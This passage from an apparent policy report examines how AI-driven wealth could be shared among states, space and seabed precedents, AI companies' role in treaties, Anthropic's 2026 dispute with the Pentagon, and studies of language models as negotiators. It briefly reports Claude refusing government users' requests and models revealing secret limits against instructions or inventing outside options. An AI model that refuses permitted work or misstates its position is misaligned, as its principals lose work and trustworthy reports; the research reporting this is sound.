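Rawls also refused to apply his rule between countries. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he imagined two equally rich countries, one of which chose to industrialise and save while the other preferred a more leisurely life. Decades later the first was twice as rich, and Rawls saw no reason to tax it for the benefit of the second. He thought rich countries should help poor ones only until the poor ones could run decent institutions of their own. His example fits AI badly, because most countries never had the money or the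 chips to build frontier AI, whereas his poorer country chose not to industrialise.

Equal shares per person would raise the leader's income from $100,000 to $137,500 per person. But its share of world income would fall from 27 per cent to under 4, and its rival would have nearly five times its total income. A government that worried about its rival would probably refuse, however much its own citizens gained. A dictator also might not pass his country's share on to its people, even though the size of the share depended on their number.

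Giving every state an equal share follows the principle of the UN General Assembly, where each member has one vote. The rule is simple and protects small countries, but it is hard to defend as a way to divide income. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get as much as India, which comes to more than $500 million per Tuvaluan. The leader and the rival would both end up poorer than they were before AI. Equality among states is a better argument for giving each one a vote, or a small minimum payment, than for dividing all the income equally.

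### Present income and contribution

Dividing the gains in proportion to present income would make every country ten times richer and leave their ranking unchanged, so no government would have to accept a relative loss. The IMF sets quotas in a similar way. But even measuring income would be contentious, because China's economy is smaller than America's at market exchange rates and larger after adjusting for local prices.

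The more serious objection is that the rule would preserve inequalities that partly result from conquest and colonial rule. The gap in average income between the leader and the rest would grow from about $90,000 to about $905,000 per person. The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that rich countries also help keep others poor today, for example by letting any ruler who seizes power sell his country's resources and borrow in its name. If he is right, present income is not a fair basis for dividing the gains.

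Rewarding contribution gives states and companies a reason to build AI, and many people feel that those who took the risk should get more. Compute is the easiest contribution to count, but it mostly shows who bought the chips. Taiwanese factories made those chips with Dutch machines, and the models learned from text written by people all over the world. Like votes based on current strength, dividing the gains by compute would encourage states to stockpile chips before the count. With the shares of compute that Plan A projects for 2040 (35, 20 and 45 per cent), the example would give 385, 220 and 495, instead of 770, 220 and 110.

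The same principle can favour different countries depending on what the parties are dividing. Plan A would also cap the number of robots each country may have, and the review *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that this will be the hardest part to negotiate because there is no natural way to split the total. China leads in robots, so the United States would object to caps based on current numbers. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead but still allow it about four times as many robots as the United States.

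### How much would a floor cost?

The best argument for dividing by need is that an extra $10,000 changes the life of someone who earns $1,000 a year and hardly affects someone who earns $100,000. Pogge proposed a version of this, the Global Resources Dividend, before AI was an issue. Countries would pay a small part of the value of the natural resources they use or sell into a fund for the world's poor. He suggested starting with about 1 per cent of world income, which in the example would be $11 trillion, or about $1,750 for each person outside the leader and the rival. An opinion article in the Ethiopian newspaper Addis Fortune (2025) suggests a similar international fund for the countries that automation hits hardest, paid for by a modest levy on the profits or computing use of the largest AI and cloud companies.

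Need is hard to define, and governments could exaggerate it. A country that has lost its call centres to AI and one that never had any might both claim to be the neediest. But a minimum income is affordable when total income has grown tenfold. Raising the average in both the rival and the rest of the world to $50,000 per person would take 305 of the 990 in new income. The true cost would be somewhat higher, because the rest of the world includes countries already above that level, which raise the average without helping the poorer ones.

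### Bargaining strength and the common good

Under Nash's rule, each party would gain the same amount over what it would have without a deal. If every party would stay at its present income without a deal, each would gain 330. If the leader could reach 500 alone while the others stayed at their present incomes, only 520 would be left to share, and the leader would end up with 673.

The practical case for dividing this way is that a state will not sign a deal that gives it less than it could get alone. With an outside option of 500, the leader would reject equal shares per person, the split by present income and the version of the need rule in the table. It could still accept the $50,000 floor, because paying for it would leave the leader with 715. But bargaining alone would not produce the floor, because the rest of the world would get only 233 and needs 315 to reach it. The leader would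 have to want to pay the difference. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists three motives for sharing. Two are altruistic: supporting economic growth in poorer countries and supporting their ability to develop technology for themselves. The third is the giver's own geopolitical interests.

Rawls denied that giving people shares according to how well they can threaten each other is a conception of justice. It also gives states a reason to develop threats. If the rival developed a credible means of sabotaging the leader's programme, so that the leader could reach only 100 alone, equal gains would give the leader 407 and the rival 327. The rival would have raised its share by about 133 without producing anything. The shares also depend on how many parties must consent to the deal. In the version without threats, if the rest of the world negotiated as two blocs instead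 of one, and both had to consent, its total would rise from 390 to 555. If the deal didn't need the rest of the world's consent, the leader and the rival could split the entire gain and leave everyone else with 60.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more general standard, the common good principle, in *Superintelligence* (2014). It holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom argued that since everyone would bear the risk of superintelligence, everyone should share in the benefits. He hoped that developers would adopt the principle early, while the gains were still remote and promising to share them required little sacrifice. He also thought the principle could allow large commercial rewards.

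The common good principle gives little guidance on how much each country should get. Every division in the table except equal shares per state would leave all three parties richer, including the one that gives the leader 770. A government could therefore sincerely endorse the principle and keep most of the money. The principle would rule out a project that made others poorer, or that imposed a large risk on them and gave them nothing in return. Negotiators would have to add a number, such as an income floor or a percentage, before anyone could tell whether a state had complied.

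### Resources nobody owns yet

A division of income on Earth could soon become unimportant if one country took most of the resources in space. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could use the solar system's resources to outgrow all the others permanently, without attacking anyone. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum essay, makes the same point about a Dyson swarm, which is a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Suppose the rival in the example had negotiated an income of 350, and the leader then earned another 10,000 in space. The rival's share of world income would fall from 32 per cent to about 3, even though no one had broken the agreement.

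Existing law is not much of an obstacle to this. The Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, requires countries to use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries" and forbids them to claim territory there, as the World Economic Forum (2016) quotes it. The treaty has no formula for sharing the benefits, and GIS Reports' *Who will own outer space?* notes that it also leaves unclear whether someone who digs up lunar soil can own it. The United States settled the question for itself in 2015 with a law that lets American businesses extract resources in space, according to the Stimson Center. It later drew up the Artemis Accords, a set of principles under which mining does not in itself count as claiming territory. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review counted fifty signatories, not including Russia or China.

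One reasonable argument for letting people keep what they extract is that secure property rights encourage investment in new industries. The Council of Economic Advisers (2021), which advises the US president, found substantial evidence for this. It estimated that private investment in space could double in eight years, partly because of President Trump's orders on the subject. The Council was assessing the policy of the president it worked for, but the general point about investment is widely accepted. This argument supports giving miners some reward, though not necessarily the whole value of an asteroid.

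Developing countries had tried to establish a stronger duty to share. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* traces the Moon Agreement of 1979 to their campaign in the United Nations for a new international economic order. The Agreement declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and calls for a system to share the benefits once mining is about to become feasible. That system should give special consideration to both the needs of developing countries and the efforts of countries that helped explore the Moon, but the Agreement does not specify how to weigh them. O'Brien, in *Beyond UNISPACE*, argues that the Agreement leaves room for private property because it bars ownership only of resources "in place", before anyone has removed them. Fewer than twenty countries have joined, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

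A better agreement on space is unlikely soon. In *Governing Outer Space*, Sandler (2025) sees no workable way at present to turn even widely accepted norms, such as rules for removing debris, into binding law. He writes that no spacefaring country would accept supervision by an international body, although they all observe the existing treaties.

### How industrial states rewrote the seabed rules

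The deep seabed has the most detailed sharing rules of any unowned resource. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the minerals there should belong to all mankind. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea turned this into a working system. An International Seabed Authority would license mining and have its own mining company, the Enterprise. A company that wanted a licence had to survey an area big enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal value. The Authority would then choose one half to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries, which gave the company a reason to divide the area fairly.

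The industrial states disliked much of the rest of the convention. Mining companies would have to sell their technology to the Enterprise, and member states would have to pay for its first mine. A limit on production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land. After 15 years of commercial mining, three-quarters of the members could change the system for all of them. The Reagan administration rejected the convention, Britain and West Germany did not sign it, and several industrial countries passed their own seabed mining laws.

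By 1993 enough countries had ratified the convention to bring it into force, but nearly all were developing countries without the technology to mine the seabed or the money to run the Authority. In 1994 they agreed to rewrite the rules. The new agreement dropped the compulsory sale of technology, the production limit, the members' duty to finance the Enterprise and the power to change the system by a three-quarters vote. It also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's governing council if it joined. Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States has still not ratified the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under American law, including for areas outside any country's waters.

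After metal prices fell and seabed mining looked much less profitable, developing countries gave up most of the terms that would have taken money or control from the industrial states. They kept the reserved areas and the principle that miners must pay the Authority. But even the reserved areas have not worked as planned. Nauru and Tonga lacked the means to explore theirs, so they sponsored subsidiaries of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, which would keep most of the profit.

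An AI settlement could run into the same problem as the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea if countries without the technology wrote generous sharing rules and the leading country stayed out. The convention had no way to stop outsiders from mining the seabed, whereas states that control the supply of chips can withhold them from a country that refuses to join. That would put pressure on most countries, but much less on the one that already has the most chips.

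### Plan A's dividend

Plan A proposes sharing the gains through a "citizen's dividend", a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. In its scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Governments would limit how much compute and how many robots each country may add each year, and companies would have to buy permits within that limit. The proceeds would pay for the dividend, according to the summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

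In the review of the scenario, the United States allows 80 million robots in 2032, and permits cost about $200,000 each. That would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per American, which is close to the review's figure of $45,000 for that year's dividend. Astral Codex Ten instead starts the dividend at $25,000 a year in 2033 and has it reach $1.6 million by 2035, because the payment rises with the production of compute.

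It is much less clear who outside the United States would receive the money. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes the dividend as paid by America out of its own growth, but a footnote in *AI 2040* assumes that the dividend helps make the average human about 200 times richer during the 2030s. The $1.6 million payment cannot plausibly be worldwide, since giving it to eight billion people in 2035 would cost more than a hundred times today's world output. Plan A promises other countries a share of AI wealth but gives no formula for it, so they would have to negotiate for their share after the two leading powers had settled their own terms.

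Most other dividend proposals are national too. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give Americans a stake in AI companies, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues instead for a global dividend, because the countries that host AI companies may otherwise capture most of the value.

Plan A is more specific about keeping the two main rivals level. If the United States grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, the American economy would become nine times larger relative to China's within ten years. The plan would therefore confine AI-driven industry to special zones, where other countries could monitor it, and limit growth to one doubling a year. A limit on growth rates divides future gains without payments between countries, but it preserves the ranking that exists when it starts.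 Some of the readers Mowshowitz quotes think China would accept equality with the United States but not a permanent second place, and that Americans would insist on staying ahead. If both claims are right, the two countries could not reach a deal on this point.

### Plan A's division of space

The plan's epilogue gives each person an equal claim to space, which they can sell. Based on its population, the leader in the example would start with under 4 per cent of the claims. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that the rich would buy up other people's claims, as happened in Russia in the 1990s, when citizens received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control. The essay proposes banning all sales. It argues that a claim to space is more than a luxury, because if people could live as long as their energy lasted, a thousand times the resources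 might mean a thousand times the lifespan.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum announcement *AI 2040 Plan A* doubts that many people could sell, because all the money on Earth might buy only a small part of the claims. Unlike Russians in the 1990s, people with a large dividend would also not be desperate for cash. But a wealthy government could still buy claims from foreigners over many years, and shares that began equal would gradually come to depend on wealth. States that wanted to prevent this would have to restrict sales across borders.

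The plan's supplement on space also considers handing out only a tenth of the resources at first, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. Later generations could then correct a bad division. But this would leave nine-tenths of the resources for states to compete over, and the supplement warns that people will maneuver for advantage if they expect shares to depend on bargaining power.

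All of this assumes that someone can enforce property rights in space. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that it is unimaginative to expect such rights to survive superintelligence. Under the plan, every probe leaving the solar system could carry an AI that stops colonists from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) supports this idea but would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

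### Income, ownership or compute?

Some forms of payment are much safer for the receiving state than others of equal value. A share of income is the easiest to arrange, but as with other forms of benefit-sharing, the leading state can stop providing it. Tying the payments to compute, as Plan A does, protects the recipient from payments that lag behind growth, but the leading state could still withhold them.

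Owning shares in AI companies gives a country a somewhat stronger claim to the gains. Norway's state fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, so it profits from AI companies without a treaty. A shareholder's income grows with the company, and a government that confiscated foreign holdings would frighten other investors. But the safety of shares depends on the courts of the country where the company is based. In 2022 the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion belonging to Russia's central bank. A small shareholding also gives a government little influence over what a company builds.

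Compute on a state's own territory is the only one of these that would let the state run its own models, defend its networks and earn an income if the agreement failed. The chips would have to come with electricity, engineers and good models, and without any way for the supplier to turn them off remotely. The state would also need a steady supply of new chips. If the world's compute doubled every year, a country that held 10 per cent of it and received nothing more would have just over 1 per cent after three years. A treaty should therefore promise a share of each year's production rather than a single delivery.

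Even a generous share may not be enough to protect a rival. Suppose each side's chance of winning a conflict equalled its share of their combined compute. If the leader had 70 per cent of the world's compute and the follower 20, the leader would win 78 per cent of the time. Under Plan A's split of 35 to 20, it would win about 64 per cent of the time. Both figures are above the roughly 56 per cent at which the follower in the earlier ten-period example had reason to fight before the leader grew stronger. Compute is not the same as military power, and nuclear weapons would make both sides far more cautious, but the calculation suggests that a rival would want something close to parity, and would care more about that than about whether its income was 200 or 350.

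Most countries could not defend themselves against a superpower, even with the largest share of the world's chips they could realistically get. They would do better to hedge by holding shares in companies from both blocs, keeping some compute at home for hospitals, banks and government, and contracting with more than one supplier. This would not stop a leader determined to cut them off, but it would make doing so slower and more expensive.

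## Should AI companies be parties alongside states?

Normally only states and international organisations make treaties, so AI companies could not sign a settlement as equal parties with the United States or China. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states. The International Court of Justice made the same distinction in 1952, after Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. Britain argued that the company's oil concession was also a treaty, because the two governments had used it to settle an earlier dispute. The court held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company.

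States bind their companies through national law instead of making them parties to treaties. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, must forbid anyone on their territory to make chemical weapons and must let international inspectors into private chemical plants. If a company turned the inspectors away, its government would be in breach. An AI settlement could bind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the same way, without their signatures.

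### Why national law may not be enough

A government may struggle to make AI companies cooperate because the companies hold the models and employ the people who understand them. Inspectors trying to work out the purpose of a training run would need engineers to explain the code and records, and an unwilling company could answer every question truthfully without being much help. If only a few hundred technical staff are essential, as Scher and colleagues suggest, a company could frustrate inspectors just by moving some of those staff to other work.

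The companies also can't see everything governments do with their models. Anthropic cannot directly see how the American military uses its AI model Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It limits military use only by contract and has no technical means of enforcing those limits. Inspectors who visited only the company would learn little about whether a government was keeping a promise on AI weapons.

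Companies can also lobby against ratification. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, so 34 senators can block it. American chemical manufacturers helped design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied for it, partly because it would have restricted their exports if the United States had stayed out. The Senate approved it in 1997 by 74 to 26. Drug companies, by contrast, opposed strict inspections under a proposed addition to the Biological Weapons Convention because inspectors might see trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, though the Bush administration had other objections too.

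AI companies have plenty of money for such a campaign. TechCentral.ie describes a $100 million fund to support AI-friendly candidates in the 2026 midterm elections, and OpenAI's efforts to stop American states from passing their own AI laws. But Congress has twice declined to block state AI laws, and the publication Transformer judged after the elections that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly. Brakel (2025), in *The White House AI Action Plan*, accuses the companies of presenting regulation as surrender to China. That argument would be weaker against a treaty that also bound China.

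### Four ways to involve companies

| Arrangement | Precedent | What the company gains | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound only through its government | Nuclear inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | No international duties of its own, and a government to argue its case | Knowledge of what the company asked for |
| Consulted | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Early influence over targets and deadlines | An independent judgment of what is feasible |
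| Voting member | International Labour Organization (ILO) | Power to delay or block new rules | Control by governments that voters can remove |
| Operating signatory | Intelsat, a satellite network | A share in a protected project and its income | Competition, and some of the right to sue |

Companies can influence a settlement even if they are not parties to it. In the late 1960s, West German nuclear companies feared that inspectors would pass on their industrial secrets. Their government took up the complaint, and negotiators limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in each plant. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme partly in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting. The International Atomic Energy Agency then had to ask its members for wider access.

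Consultation worked better for the ozone layer. American producers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, lobbied against regulation in the early 1980s, but in 1986 their trade association came out in favour of an international limit. The producers expected the US government to act anyway, and preferred rules that would also apply to their European competitors. DuPont, the largest producer, restarted its research on substitutes that year. Governments agreed in 1987 to halve production of the main CFCs, and later to end it. Industry experts then advised them on how quickly each use could stop. But companies with substitutes to sell also helped judge which substitutes were acceptable. Some of these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to agree in 2016 to reduce them as well.

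AI companies have less reason to cooperate than DuPont had. CFCs brought in about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could expect to sell their replacements at a higher price. A limit on frontier AI capabilities would affect the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI, and they have no substitute to sell in place of more capable models.

Employers have their own votes in the International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual conference, and they vote individually. A new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If every employer delegate voted against a convention, they would need only about one in nine of the other delegates to join them to defeat it. A convention that passes binds only the states that ratify it. Employers can also obstruct the ILO's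 existing work. In 2012 they disputed whether an older convention protected the right to strike, and the committee that examines the worst breaches could not review any cases that year.

This model would transfer badly to AI. Employers in the ILO come from nearly every country, and workers have as many votes as employers. The leading AI developers are almost all American or Chinese, and nobody represents the people affected by their business in the way that unions represent workers. Other governments could see seats for three American companies as three more votes for the United States, and Chinese companies would be unlikely to vote against Beijing.

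Intelsat gave companies the largest role. Governments set it up in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite network. Under its permanent rules of 1973, governments signed one agreement and the bodies that would operate the system signed another. Most of the operators were state telephone administrations, but the American signatory was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose. Signatories paid for the satellites and voted on the board in proportion to their use of the network, though none could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. Comsat began with 61 per cent of the investment, and its share fell as other countries used the network more. Governments kept a separate assembly with one vote each.

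An AI version of Intelsat might let companies own and run a joint training project under rules that governments set. This would use the companies' expertise and give them a reason to make the agreement last. But Intelsat's members could not set up rival networks that would do it significant economic harm, and an American appeals court ruled in 1991 that a competitor could not sue Comsat under antitrust law for its actions as a signatory. Similar protection for a few AI companies would be worth far more. Companies and governments that ran such a project together might also find it easy to drop the terms that protected everyone else.

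Companies could also sign contracts directly with an international authority, without getting a vote on its rules. A company that wants to mine the deep seabed signs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, and a state has to sponsor it. An AI authority could license large training runs in the same way, on condition that the company admitted inspectors and made its engineers available to answer questions. The company would then owe these duties to the authority as well as to its own government. Together with early consultation, this seems the best way to get the companies' knowledge without giving them a veto.

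### How independent are the companies in 2026?

Company votes or signatures would add little if companies always did what their governments told them. The best recent test of whether they do is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It did not think Claude could carry out the latter reliably.

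On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. He said he would otherwise declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it.

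The government had never used the supply-chain label against an American company in this way, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026). Government lawyers later retreated from the ban on all business, and by April contractors could deal with Anthropic again except on certain Pentagon work, as JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explains. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

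Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully check. The judge also noted that the department had kept negotiating after the ban, telling Anthropic "we are very close here", and was discussing sensitive work involving the company's newer model, Mythos.

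A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). The majority accepted that a supplier who trains its own restrictions into a model might leave the military with a tool that fails when needed. It noted that Claude had refused requests from government users more than once, and that Anthropic and the department had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current operation overseas. The refusals are weaker evidence than they sound, because in the incident the government cited repeatedly in California, the national public health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security work. On free speech, the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for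 its opinions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed several earlier rulings that had favoured the executive. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, also warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk.

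The US government has also controlled the release of models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own.

An American AI company can therefore refuse its government, sue it and sometimes win, but it suffers serious harm in the process. This weakens the argument that a settlement needs company signatures because Washington could not otherwise make the companies obey. Washington already has strong ways to pressure them, although a lasting limit on training would probably need a new law. The dispute also shows why a foreign government should not count on a company's scruples. China might be glad that Anthropic would not let Claude run autonomous weapons, but the September ruling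 lets the Pentagon buy from another company.

### The windfall clause

A company could also make promises about its profits without waiting for a treaty. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and several colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which an AI company would commit in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits. They suggested rates that would rise in steps, like income tax, as profits grew relative to the world's total output.

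| Profits as a share of world output | Share of that slice given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | Nothing |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 to 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Above 10 per cent | 50 per cent |

With world output at $110 trillion, a company would start paying once its annual profit reached $110 billion, roughly what the most profitable technology companies already earn. A company with profits of $2.2 trillion would give away about $230 billion. O'Keefe and his colleagues thought companies might agree because the promise costs little as long as such profits are unlikely, and could win them goodwill from governments and staff. They also thought American company law would probably allow such a promise.

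The thresholds are tied to world output, so if AI increased that output tenfold, the company with profits of $2.2 trillion would owe only about $11 billion. A company could also shift profits to a subsidiary not covered by the clause, or persuade its shareholders to abandon the clause. The money would probably go to a charitable fund, so poor countries would depend on the people who ran the fund as well as on the company.

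No leading AI company appears to have adopted the windfall clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the company instead. Governments that wanted a windfall clause to last would do better to write it into a settlement as a tax and agree on who receives the money.

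### Would the companies oppose a settlement?

*AI 2040* predicts that the leading companies will strongly oppose Plan A. It argues that they are the ones who would gain power if nobody intervened, and that they will find reasons to believe that keeping that power is best for America and humanity.

Recent statements from the companies suggest more support than that. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the text and company endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI wrote that the world may at some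 point need to pace AI progress and that it hoped to contribute to US government-led work. Neither company asked for a vote. Senior people at Google DeepMind also signed, but Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was notably absent.

The case for believing the companies is that each would like to be more careful but fears losing ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that nobody raced. A limit on all of them would remove this dilemma. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the companies to negotiate such a limit among themselves and have outsiders verify it. That might be illegal, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their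 products, a problem that one of the OpenAI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" mentioned. Companies therefore have a practical reason to want governments to impose the limit.

But the letter committed its signatories to very little. They supported developing tools that somebody might use later. Only about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's signed it. Investors, who have paid for data centres expecting rapid growth, did not sign.

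AI companies' attitude would probably depend on the terms. A common ceiling would keep today's leaders ahead and could keep newcomers out, but Plan A's requirement to publish their algorithms would give that lead away to competitors. A company could therefore sincerely sign "Pacing the Frontier" and then spend heavily to defeat Plan A in the Senate. Before drafting anything, negotiators could ask each company whether it would accept inspectors and publication as well as a ceiling.

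## How well do AI systems negotiate and advise on foreign policy?

Negotiators of a settlement on AI will probably use AI to prepare for the talks, and some governments may let it bargain over details. Researchers have tested language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as buyers and sellers, as players of strategy games and as national leaders in imaginary crises. The models often reach agreements and usually identify what the other side wants, but they make poor use of that information. Their behaviour in simulated crises depends heavily on how researchers design the simulation. AI companies have since replaced nearly all the models tested with much stronger ones.

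### Why the evidence is thin

*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) screened 79,954 publications from 2018 to April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 that tested AI on foreign policy. Five dealt with real-world matters such as territorial disputes and military crises, and seven used games like Diplomacy and Civilization as substitutes. The true number is somewhat higher, because the list lacks at least two crisis simulations from early 2026. It also leaves out general tests of negotiation, and governments may have run secret tests. Even so, there is very little research on a use of AI that could help start or prevent a war.

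Pozniak and Sania give three reasons why statecraft is hard to test. First, it is hard to represent in a test. A chess program chooses among legal moves, but a diplomat who faces a demand for inspections could offer chips, money or a later deadline, or propose abolishing the body that makes the demand. Second, nobody knows the right answers. States hide what they want, and nobody can observe how Stalin would have responded to a different American offer in 1946. Third, people disagree about what counts as success. A government may want security, income, legitimacy and re-election at once, so writing a scoring rule requires a political choice.

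Secrecy adds to these problems. Records of real negotiations would be the best test material, but they are also what governments are least willing to release. Governments also have reasons to hide which AI systems they use, and their suppliers rarely want to publicise failures.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Good negotiators trade things they care little about for things they care about a lot. In talks on AI, a follower state that worries more about its safety than its income might accept a smaller share of the profits in return for more compute. To make such trades, a negotiator has to work out the other side's priorities and ask for something in return for satisfying them.

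In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested these two skills separately. They had two copies of the Chinese model Qwen3-235B bargain over ten terms of a car deal, including the price and the warranty. Each copy had its own private scoring of the terms. In some runs, one or both also received a ranked list of what the other wanted. A score of 0 means a deal no better than walking away, and 1 means an ideal deal.

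| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13 per cent |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12 per cent |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22 per cent |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14 per cent |

When only the seller knew the other's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did slightly worse. The models' written reasoning shows that they understood the priorities, but sellers tended to use them to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything valuable in return. The final price also depended far more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then made both sides name a concession and a matching demand before every offer. The individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

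The seller's loss of 0.044 is small and could be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the information did not help the seller than that it did harm. The failure rates are noisy too, since a second set of talks in which neither side had a list failed only 5 per cent of the time. When both sides had lists, their combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148, and they left fewer mutual gains unused. Two governments that both used such a system might therefore get a slightly better deal overall, but each would risk its own AI conceding something valuable for nothing in a text with hundreds of clauses.

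### Ignoring a strong hand

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models take account of their outside options. A seller would accept no less than $225,000 for a house, and a buyer could pay no more than $235,000. Neither knew the other's limit. People in this position typically settled at $230,000, which splits the gain equally, as Nash's rule would. Four OpenAI models, each bargaining against a copy of itself, settled lower. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically agreed on $225,000, so the buyer got the entire gain. Some of the sellers revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions.

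The researchers then changed the two sides' bargaining power by rewriting their instructions. A strong seller had plenty of interested buyers and no need to hurry, while a weak one had to sell during a recession. This made little difference to the price. With a full description of the house, GPT-4.1-nano typically sold for $235,000 whether the seller was strong or weak, and GPT-4o-mini sold for $225,000 in both cases. An adviser would serve a government badly if it recommended the same terms whether or not the country could manage without a deal.

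The models also sometimes invented outside options. The model o4-mini did so in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for people. Human diplomats bluff too, but a government would want to know when its AI was bluffing.

Shah and colleagues' evidence cannot support their conclusion that better models do not negotiate better. All four models were small, cheap versions from one company, and none was the strongest available even in 2025. Part of the result may also come from the instructions. In the tests of bargaining power, the instructions gave the buyer a target price of $225,000, exactly the seller's minimum, so many buyers unsurprisingly opened at that price.

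### Being pleasant, and being hacked

Instructions can greatly affect how well an AI system negotiates. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The organisers paired every entry with every other, for about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a rental contract and a job. All the negotiators ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

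Negotiators told to be friendly reached more deals but took a smaller share of the gains from those deals, while those told to be assertive took a larger share. Governments deciding whether their AI should sound tough or agreeable would face the same trade-off. A somewhat worse deal may be worth accepting if failure to agree could mean war or sabotage.

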